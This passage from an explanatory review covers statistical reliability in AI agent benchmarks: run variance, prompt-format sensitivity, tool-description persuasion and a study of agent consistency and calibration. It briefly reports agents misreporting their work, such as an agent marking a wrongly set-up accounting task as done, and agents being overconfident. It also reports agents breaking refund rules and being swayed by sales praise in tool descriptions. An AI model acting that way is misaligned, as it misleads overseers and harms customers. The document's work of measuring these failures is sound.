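*σ* is the standard deviation between rounds and Δ is the true gain the tester wants to detect. The factor 2.80 gives an 80% chance of detecting that gain with a test that has a 5% false alarm rate when there is no difference. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes 9 rounds per agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of rounds because Δ is squared. On 500 tasks, 36 rounds for each of two agents come to 36,000 runs. A ten-point gain needs only one round per agent to detect.

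Gains can be even harder to detect for methods that improve an agent's scaffold automatically. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) looked at nine papers on such methods and found that half of the reported gains were 3.4 points or less. To detect a gain of 3.4 points, researchers would have to repeat each method independently 5 to 23 times, depending on the test. A quarter of the gains were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a gain of 1.2 points would take 33 to 181 repetitions. Each repetition means running the whole improvement process again.

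A team that cares about one particular job can't average out luck over many tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late. They scored each result by the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tested six agents, built from three scaffolds with two models each, and ran each agent 52 times under fixed settings.

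The typical standard deviation between runs of one agent was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst agents' averages. When two agents used the same model and each was averaged over three runs, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible comparisons. By the same kind of calculation as above, telling two scaffolds apart on one model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

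A few runs can still give a team a better program, even though it would need many more to tell which agent is better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka discarded the runs that broke the rules on using data, then kept the remaining run that scored best on data the agents could use. With three attempts, this raised the median result on hidden data from 0.7412 to 0.7493.

### Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

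Running more rounds on the same 500 tasks does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In the simple model of DeepSWE-preview, going from one round to 36 cuts the standard error due to run-to-run variation from 1.4 points to 0.2, but the standard error due to the choice of tasks stays at 1.6 points.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, some of this uncertainty cancels out in the comparison between them, because a sample with many hard tasks lowers both scores. It cancels completely only if the better agent's advantage is the same on every task.

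In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues work out how to divide a limited number of runs among tasks. Suppose a tester can do 400 runs, and success rates vary between tasks five times as much as results vary between runs of one task. With 100 tasks and four runs each, the standard error is 68% lower than with ten tasks and 40 runs each. This advice to use more tasks doesn't conflict with Bjarnason and colleagues' call for more rounds, since a tester who already uses all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified can only add runs.

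Mustahsan and colleagues also propose that testers report a number that medical researchers use to check whether a measurement gives similar results when they repeat it. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = *σ*ᵦ² / (*σ*ᵦ² + *σ*ᵥᵥ²)

Here *σ*ᵦ² is the variance between tasks, and *σ*ᵥᵥ² is the variance between runs of the same task. Agent B from the first section, which always solves the same six tasks out of ten, has an ICC of 1. Agent A, which has a 60% chance on every task, has an ICC of 0. For DeepSWE-preview, the simple model gives an ICC of 0.56, so a little over half of the variance comes from differences between tasks and the rest from chance.

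They tested the idea with 64 runs per question on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The table shows the results for two older OpenAI models on the 26 hardest questions. The variance between runs can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Accuracy | Variance between tasks | Variance between runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
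| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |

GPT-5's results varied about twice as much between runs of the same question as GPT-4o's, although Mustahsan and colleagues interpret GPT-5's higher ICC as a sign that it is more consistent. GPT-4o has a low ICC because it fails nearly every question, so its success rate differs little between questions. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every task would have an ICC of zero, even though most users would be very happy with it.

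This casts doubt on Mustahsan and colleagues' rule for replacing one agent with another, which is to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several documents, GPT-5 with web search answered 77.3% correctly and GPT-4o with web search 63.5%, but GPT-5 had the lower ICC, 0.50 compared with 0.74. GPT-5 varied more from run to run, but its lower ICC is no reason to think that the gain in accuracy was luck. The ICC is more informative alongside the variance between runs, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting.

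Their estimates also show how many runs it takes to measure consistency. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.43 with two runs per question, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. A tester with only a few runs would have overestimated how much of the variation came from differences between questions.

### Newer models on longer and messier tasks

Newer models' results still vary. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 106 office tasks in real web applications, such as accounting and customer management programs. Most of the tasks took more than 100 steps. The best models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each completed only four tasks (3.8%). With partial credit for intermediate results, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9%.

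Four of the models attempted every task three times, and the best of three attempts scored roughly eight points higher than a single attempt, again with partial credit. The gain reflects how much the runs varied, since taking the best of several attempts raises the score whenever they differ.

SaaS-Bench contains a clearer case of a spreading error than the Django example. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to set up a company called Arcturus Digital as a customer in an accounting program, then record invoices and a payment. Instead, it created a private customer named Elena Vasquez, the company's contact person, and attached all the later records to her. The program displayed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance, and the agent noted that this part was done. The check for the right customer was worth only one point out of 33, but four later checks worth nine points also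 failed because they looked for records under the company's name.

Shi and colleagues explain the low completion rates with a calculation. If a task has 12 checks and the agent passes each with a probability of 95%, it passes all of them only 54% of the time. This assumes the checks are independent, but in the accounting example one mistake caused five failures, which suggests they are not. When failures cluster like this, an agent completes more tasks than the calculation predicts from the same average pass rate. But a long task still gives the agent many chances to make a mistake that causes the whole task to fail.

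A more recent test covers everyday requests, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced it in November for the OpenClaw Foundation, a nonprofit whose own scaffold is among those tested. The first results covered 12 models and 53,100 runs, and a December update, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), extends this to 19 models and 84,600 runs. Each model ran in up to five scaffolds and at three levels of reasoning, attempting each of 100 tasks three times in every combination. A typical task comes with nearly 200 files, some outdated or contradictory, and the agent passes only if it meets every requirement.

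| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| All models and scaffolds | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |

GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, had the highest average of the 19 models, but it had mixed results in 26% of the groups of three attempts. If it had a 62.5% chance of success on every task, its pass@3 would be 94.7% and its pass^3 24.4%, so about 70% of the groups would be mixed. The actual share is much lower because here too the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Its average was again much steadier than its results on single tasks. In the scaffold Hermes, its score had a standard deviation of 0.3 points over the three attempts, but it succeeded all three times in only 51.3% of the groups.

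These measures are easy to misread. GPT-6 Astra scored 75% on pass@3 and 49% on pass^3 in one test, and both figures come from the same runs. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, mistakenly reported them as a drop in accuracy when the testers repeated the test.

The large number of runs also makes the ranking at the top look more certain than it is. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol are within 1.1 points of one another. Each score comes from 4,500 runs on only 100 tasks, and a different set of 100 tasks could easily change the order. For the five best models, scores typically differed by 9.6 points between scaffolds, compared with 7.9 points between models using the same scaffold.

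Some of the variation may come from the grading rather than the agents. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded the attempts at 90 of the 100 tasks, judging each attempt once. Koc and colleagues had people review a sample of 278 of its verdicts on single requirements, and the reviewers agreed with 250. Of the 80 requirements the model had marked as failed, the reviewers thought 16 had been met. One such error is enough to make an otherwise perfect attempt count as a failure.

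The pass rate also depends heavily on what the test requires. In one task, the agent had to recommend a restaurant and name the files behind its decision on budget and timing. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220. In 518 attempts, it failed solely because the answer did not name the required files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

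## The same question in a different format

Writing a prompt involves small choices about layout, such as whether to put a colon after the word "Answer". Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much these choices affected the models of the time.

Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five solved examples and a new question. A program varied only the formatting around these texts. It could write a label such as "Passage" in capitals or lower case, replace the colon after it with a dash or a line break, change the spacing, or number the options with Roman numerals instead of letters. It never replaced a label with a synonym, so every format of a task meant the same thing.

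The study tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of a small model called Falcon, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. When the researchers tried ten random formats per task on the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points for the middle-sized LLaMA-2. When they searched 320 formats, the gap reached 87.6 points for the largest LLaMA-2 on one task. In the same search, GPT-3.5 had a maximum gap of 56.2 points and a median of 6.4. Searching more formats can widen the gap but not narrow it, so the largest figures show how bad an unlucky choice could be. Most users would have seen much smaller differences.

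In one task, a model had to say whether a stereotype in a short passage concerned gender, profession, race or religion. It was right 4.3% of the time when the labels were "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% of the time without the colons. In another task, changing the labels from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. These are selected examples, and about 89% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by less than five points.

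Testers could not solve the problem by using one good format for every model. When one format beat another on the smallest LLaMA-2 model, it also did so on the middle-sized one in only 57% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A test that uses a single format could therefore favour one model over another by accident.

### How a format changes a choice

Sclar and colleagues suggest that a prompt's format shifts the probabilities of a model's possible answers. They recorded a LLaMA-2 model's internal state just before it produced its first answer token. A simple classifier could identify which of ten formats the prompt had used from that state alone, with at least 98% accuracy on every task they analysed. The format evidently affects the internal state from which the model computes these probabilities, though this doesn't prove that the effect causes the errors.

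Even a small shift can have a large effect. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, and the score of the first is 0.1 higher. At temperature 1, the softmax gives the first action a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)) = 52.5%

Now suppose a new format moves the difference by 0.3, so that the first action's score is 0.2 lower than the second's. The probability of choosing the first action falls to 45.0%. An agent that samples its actions will choose the first one about 75 fewer times in 1,000 runs, which few users would notice. At temperature zero, the agent goes from always choosing the first action to never choosing it.

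The same shift would have much less effect in the refund dispute, where checking the order scores a full point higher than escalating. If those were the only two options, the probability of checking would fall from 73% to 67% at temperature 1, and the choice would not change at temperature zero. A format change, like a rounding error, matters most when two options are nearly tied, but it can shift the scores by much more than a rounding error does.

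But near-ties alone can't explain a fall from 82.6% to 4.3%. Guessing among four equally common types would give 25%, so the format with colons probably pushed the model towards the same wrong answer on most passages. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found a similar effect in GPT-5.4, a much newer model, on a legal task where about half of the correct answers were "yes". With a prompt that included solved examples, the model answered "yes" 98.7% of the time. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and got 143 of 154 cases right.

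Pass/fail scoring can also magnify a small shift in performance. If a task has 20 steps and a new wording lowers the chance of getting each one right from 99% to 97%, the chance of completing the whole task falls from 82% to 54%.

A model may also have learned during training to rely on surface features. If a phrase usually goes with subtraction in the training texts, the model may subtract whenever the phrase appears, even when the problem calls for a different operation. The wrong answer can then have a high probability, and sampling at a higher temperature will not help much.

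### New names, new numbers and an irrelevant clause

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) looked for this kind of learned dependence in school arithmetic. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question set. In a further experiment, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

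In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
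| Gemma2-9B (Google) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names in a question made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match questions to patterns from their training data rather than reason formally. They also found that the irrelevant clause usually still lowered accuracy when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the clause.

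The evidence from changing names and numbers is weaker than it looks, because chance could explain the spread in Gemma2-9B's scores. Its best and worst scores on the 50 versions were more than 12 points apart, which Mirzadeh and colleagues present as a sign of fragility. But each version has only 100 questions. If the model had a 79% chance of solving each one, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, which is more than the 3.0 points observed.

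The drop in the average is also in dispute. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed 20 models and found a statistically significant effect in only eight. The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder and explain some or all of the decline in several models. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under a test other researchers prefer, but think extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

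This dispute hardly affects the finding about the irrelevant clause, which lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points. That drop is good evidence that models in 2024 chose operations based on surface cues. It is weak evidence about current models, and the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, already fell only half as much.

### Blaming the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options as the next piece of text, instead of reading the model's answer. A model that would naturally begin with "The correct answer is" may assign all the options tiny probabilities, so their order may mean very little. On tests with free answers, a program may look for an exact phrase and reject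 a correct synonym.

They tested four small open models and three commercial ones, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six sets of questions. They put each question into 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats, and ran every model at temperature zero. They scored the answers with the conventional method, where one existed, and then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

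On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the conventional score of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which can't be right if the standard deviation is so small.) The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier across templates. The average correlation between the rankings from any two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order.

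Conventional scoring did just as well on mathematics problems, where the program could recognise that two differently written expressions were equal. This supports Hua and colleagues' view that crude matching is the problem. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also supports it, having collected 140,000 answers from four models and found that differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether a program could extract an answer from the text.

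Still, the judge does not remove all the variation. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each set, with one model per set. For 73% of the questions, the answer was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, that share was 48%. The agreement shows that templates hardly affect the average. As with repeated runs of coding agents, the changes in both directions nearly cancel out. Hua and colleagues take the agreement as proof that templates hardly matter, but a user who asks one question in one wording does not benefit from a steady average.

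Some of the 27% may be ordinary variation between identical requests, which the study did not measure by repeating each template.

The scoring method also can't fully explain the 2023 results. Sclar and colleagues found large gaps between formats when they ranked option probabilities, which Hua and colleagues criticise, but also when they used text matching. The better format could also differ between the two methods. Removing the colons raised accuracy on the stereotype task in the example above, but in an example scored by text matching, the version without colons did worse, at 33.2% compared with 61.2%.

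For an agent, satisfying a strict parser may also be part of the job. A scaffold has to turn the model's text into a tool call, and it may reject a sensible reply in the wrong format. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) tested models on finding the smallest set of facts that is enough to determine a decision. The scaffold required each action in JSON, a structured data format. In 55 of 120 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 twice wrote out its reasoning instead, so the scaffold ended the run and recorded a score of zero. A lenient judge might have found something useful in those replies, but a company running the same scaffold would have had no result.

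### Smaller effects and occasional collapses in newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models and six open ones on questions altered in many ways. They introduced typos, deleted minor words, put extra spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, added text such as a persona, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. Checks by people and a language model found that 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information.

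The table shows four of the models. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of its kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos and other word damage | Characters around the prompt | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
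| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference to three of the four models. GPT-5 did worse, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, which probably understates what it can do. They also ran each prompt only once, so some of the drops reflect chance. Even when Claude Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its average drop from three kinds of word damage was still 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning.

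Other tests found small effects in most models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what they would attend to first in situations such as rain starting to fall on both a watercolour painting and a dog in a waterproof coat. Rewording 262 of these questions produced no statistically reliable shift in the choices. *The Format Tax* (2026) varied the required answer format. GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points on average when it had to write in a structured format, but three newer models, including its successor GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or nothing.

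Occasionally, a model still fails badly when the format changes. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave models 40 or more instructions to follow in an essay, written as a plain list, as prose or as a table. Most models' results differed by no more than about 2.5 points between formats, but the share of instructions that Gemini Flash followed was up to 18.1 points lower when they were not in a plain list. Its reply often contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its internal check of the rules, so even a lenient judge would have failed it.

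The effect of layout and phrasing on average scores has therefore probably shrunk since 2023, at least for strong models. The comparison is loose, because Sclar and colleagues searched for the best and worst formats on each task, while the newer studies mostly test a few chosen changes. The broad tests also leave out the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Even when the average effect is small, a particular prompt can still make a model's score collapse, as happened to GPT-5.4 on the legal task.

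### Tool descriptions

An agent's prompt also contains descriptions of its tools, often written by the companies that provide the tools. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and a small open model use it up to ten times as often, although the tool itself had not changed.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) measured how much a model's choice of tool is affected by praise that no one could check, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, received a request and the descriptions of two tools, and had to call one. Combining four kinds of praise in a tool's description raised the share of trials in which the model chose that tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A specific, checkable claim worked about as well as a single superlative. These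 results are provisional because raters who don't know the phrases' purpose have yet to assess them.

The order of the tools mattered even more. When the two descriptions were identical, each model chose the first tool about 86% of the time. Since the models ran at temperature zero, a slight preference for the first position would be enough to decide most ties. As expected from the score example, position did not affect nano's choice when one tool clearly could not do the job because it covered the wrong region or language.

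Praise never led either model to choose a tool with the wrong coverage, but it led both to make more errors when the limit was a number. Nano chose a tool whose limit was too small in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. For mini, the share rose from zero to 21%. Some of these cases required converting units, such as comparing a 300 MB file with limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. Listing the limits in separate fields and removing the praise raised nano's share of correct choices from 49% to 88%. Most of that gain came from removing the praise, since nano chose correctly in 84% of trials when the description was ordinary prose without it.

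Larger models are also affected. In a less controlled experiment by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the tool with the sales pitch in 68% of trials. It also tended to choose the tool listed second, picking the first of two neutral descriptions only 21% of the time.

The wording of the user's question can affect whether a model calls a tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, asked open models questions about molecules and gave them a program that always returned the right answer. Qwen3-8B called the program under four of five wordings and answered one example question correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the program's result in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five.

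Changing the wording typically moved the difference between two models' scores by two points when the result was in the prompt, and by 17 when the models had to decide whether to call the program. For the molecule questions, this extra sensitivity disappeared with a second description of the tools, and also when the models used their built-in format for tool calls, so a developer may be able to fix such a problem without changing the model. But with tools that returned only intermediate results, some sensitivity remained even in the built-in format.

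### When a different answer is right

A model's behaviour should change when a new wording adds information. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 58% to 75% when an extra sentence instructed the models to drop any fact whose removal left the decision the same. That sentence explains how to do the task, so the improvement isn't evidence of brittleness. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) found that the format of a tool's inputs affected five models' choices more than the tool's name did, which is also reasonable if the format shows whether the tool fits the request.

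Other cases are harder to judge. In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' questions, a shopper buys ten loaves of sourdough at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. The question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the shopper plans to give three of the loaves and two of the muffins to charity. The official answer is $60, the difference in cost before any donation. Two OpenAI models subtracted the donated items and answered $39. They were wrong about what the shopper paid, but people seldom add a condition to a question unless it matters, so a human reader might also wonder whether the question was about the food that remained.

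Sclar and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only details such as punctuation and capitals, which left out most of the ways in which real requests differ. Some testers now go further and paraphrase the requests given to whole agents, but they have to decide for each pair of wordings whether the same action is right for both. In the refund dispute, a customer who writes "I want a refund" is making a request, while one who writes "Could I get a refund?" may only be asking about the rules. An agent that issued a refund to both would look robust in a test that treated the two wordings as equivalent, even though it might have paid a customer who had not asked for the money.

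## Fifteen models tested for reliability as assistants and service agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tested whether agents built on 15 models would succeed again on the same request, cope with a customer who phrased it differently and notice their own mistakes. An agent's accuracy on a test does not measure these aspects of reliability. The researchers conclude that accuracy rose quickly over 24 months, while reliability improved only slightly.

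The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Each model attempted 165 questions from GAIA, the test that requires searching the web, using files and reasoning through several steps. Each also worked on the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. Agents looked better at judging their own work on these 26 tasks than on all 50, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent seem overconfident.

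Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. It also faced five paraphrases of each request, tools that sometimes failed, and tools whose inputs and outputs were formatted differently. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

Rabanser and colleagues sort the results into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

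- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way in identical runs.
- Robustness is whether it keeps its accuracy when wording, tools or formats change.
- Predictability is whether its confidence indicates how likely it is to be right.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

Reliability engineers calculate the probability that a machine will work without failure. Rabanser and colleagues think nobody can yet do this for an agent, because there is no fixed list of the requests, tools and websites it will encounter.

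### Consistent success and consistent failure

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If it succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, the task's score is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 |

At a success rate of 50%, the next result is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The formula is equivalent to 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which multiplies the variance of a single run by four and subtracts it from 1, giving a score between 0 and 1. Agent A from the first section, which has a 60% chance on every task, scores 0.04, while Agent B, which always solves the same six tasks out of ten, scores 1.

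An agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency. On the hardest GAIA questions, the variances that Mustahsan and colleagues measured would give GPT-4o a score of 0.82 and GPT-5 only 0.62, although GPT-5 answered far more questions correctly. A model's score can therefore fall when the model improves, as it does from 1 to 0 on a task that the model used to fail every time and now solves half the time.

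Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both tests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more. But some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks every time. The researchers give a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions than on its easier ones.

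Readers found a mistake in how an earlier draft calculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from that draft may be wrong. Outcome consistency scores also make erratic agents look a little steadier than they are, because each task was run only five times. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average.

The study also compared the agents' actions across runs, and found that they chose similar actions but varied the order. Suppose an agent searches the web, reads a file and does a calculation in one run, and reads the file, searches and calculates in another. It gets a full score of 1 for its choice of actions, because it used each one equally often in both runs, but only 0.33 for their order, because turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits. Rabanser and colleagues see the changes in order as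 a weakness in planning, though the order may not matter if, for example, the agent has to look up two unrelated facts. The cost of a run also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, which makes it harder to budget for an agent.

### Paraphrases, failing tools and renamed fields

The researchers scored robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy after a change by its accuracy before it, and capped the result at 1. If accuracy falls from 60% to 48%, the score is 0.8. An agent that solves 60 tasks out of 100 before the change and a different 60 after it still scores 1, so the score doesn't reflect gains and losses on individual tasks that cancel out, as they partly did in the experiments on prompt formats.

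GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. One question asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase read "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". Another already mentioned France and asked about Paris, so the agent no longer had to identify the country or its capital. The researchers filtered out very short paraphrases but don't describe checking whether the others were as hard as the original.

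When the wording changed, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several models lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each test gives an agent. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same booking change. An agent in GAIA can search the whole web, so it may start with a different query and end up on different pages.

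The agents coped much better with failing tools. A program made each tool call fail with a probability of 0.2, simulating problems such as timeouts, server errors and request limits. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but have trouble with paraphrases.

The test of failing tools was milder than its failure rate of 0.2 suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the test program retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. In a run with ten tool calls, the agent would see at least one error about 19% of the time, so even an agent that gave up at the first error would keep about 81% of its accuracy. Scores close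 to 1 suggest that agents recover from some errors, but the test provides little evidence of how they would cope with a tool that stays broken.

Most agents also did well when the tools' formats changed. In τ-bench, the field "flight_number" might become "flightNumber", and a departure at 14:00 might appear as 2:00 PM. On GAIA, this test also altered the question, for example by removing capitals and adding "please" and "thank you". This overlap with the paraphrase test makes the contrast between the two less clear.

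The study changed one thing at a time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which also tests repeated runs, paraphrases and tool failures in combination, argues that changing them separately misses how their effects interact. An agent that handles a paraphrase and a timeout separately may still fail when both happen in the same run.

### Whether an agent knows when it is wrong

A company could let an agent handle the cases it is sure about and send the rest to a person. This only works if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. An agent's average confidence can match its success rate even if it is just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

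An agent that always reports 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, usually counting ties as half. This agent's discrimination is no better than chance, because it gives its successes and failures the same rating.

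A second agent also succeeds 80% of the time, but reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

| | Calibration | Discrimination | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Reports 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The combined score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second agent is slightly worse calibrated but much more useful. If each agent handles 100 cases and a person has time to check 20, checking the second agent's low-rated cases would find all 20 of its errors. A random check of 20 of the first agent's cases would find about four errors.

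Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has not improved on GAIA, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones. On τ-bench, it has generally improved, but from a very low level. Most models were no more accurate on the cases where they were most confident than on a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and the gain was modest. Nearly all the agents were also severely overconfident on τ-bench.

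Rabanser and colleagues think that training has made models less overconfident. Rising accuracy alone could also improve calibration, even if models got no better at recognising when they are right. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 85%, its calibration score rises from 0.60 to 0.95, while its discrimination stays at 0.50. This would explain why calibration improved but discrimination did not.

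Other methods might work better than asking the agent to assess itself. The researchers mention having a second model judge the trajectory, or reading signs of uncertainty from the model's internal state. They chose self-assessment because providers of leading models usually do not give users access to internal states, and a second model adds cost and delay.

### Small gains in the overall score

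The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is measured by the Brier-based score. Over the 24 months, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose on both. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy.

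The average excludes safety, because averaging it in would still give a high score to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. GPT-4o checked the trajectories for broken rules and found markedly fewer in the most recent leading models. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The overall score probably understates how fast the models improved. Most models already coped well with failing tools and changed formats, so these two measures, which make up two ninths of the score, had little room to rise. Consistency can also fall when a model begins to solve tasks it used to fail. The temperature settings may have hidden some progress too. The researchers set the temperature to zero for ordinary models, but reasoning models had no adjustable temperature and kept their makers' defaults. Five of the six reasoning models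 date from 2025 or 2026, so the newer models may have been sampled more randomly than the older ones. This may not matter much, since a temperature of zero did not make scores steadier in Bjarnason and colleagues' software-repair experiment.

The predictability score, by contrast, rises with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at recognising its failures. An agent whose confidence always equals its accuracy, but which cannot tell which tasks it will fail, gets a combined score of 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. The overall score therefore depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. The individual results are more informative, and the lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA is the hardest to attribute to the scoring.

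### How accurate an agent would have to be

One objection to the study is that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely report 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

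Accuracy limits how large such differences in outcome consistency can be. Under the formula for outcome consistency, the lowest possible score at an average accuracy of *a* is (2*a* − 1)², reached when all tasks have the same success rate. Scores can range from 0.04 to 1 at 60% accuracy, from 0.64 to 1 at 90%, and from 0.96 to 1 at 99%. The objection is therefore stronger at higher accuracy, at least for consistency.

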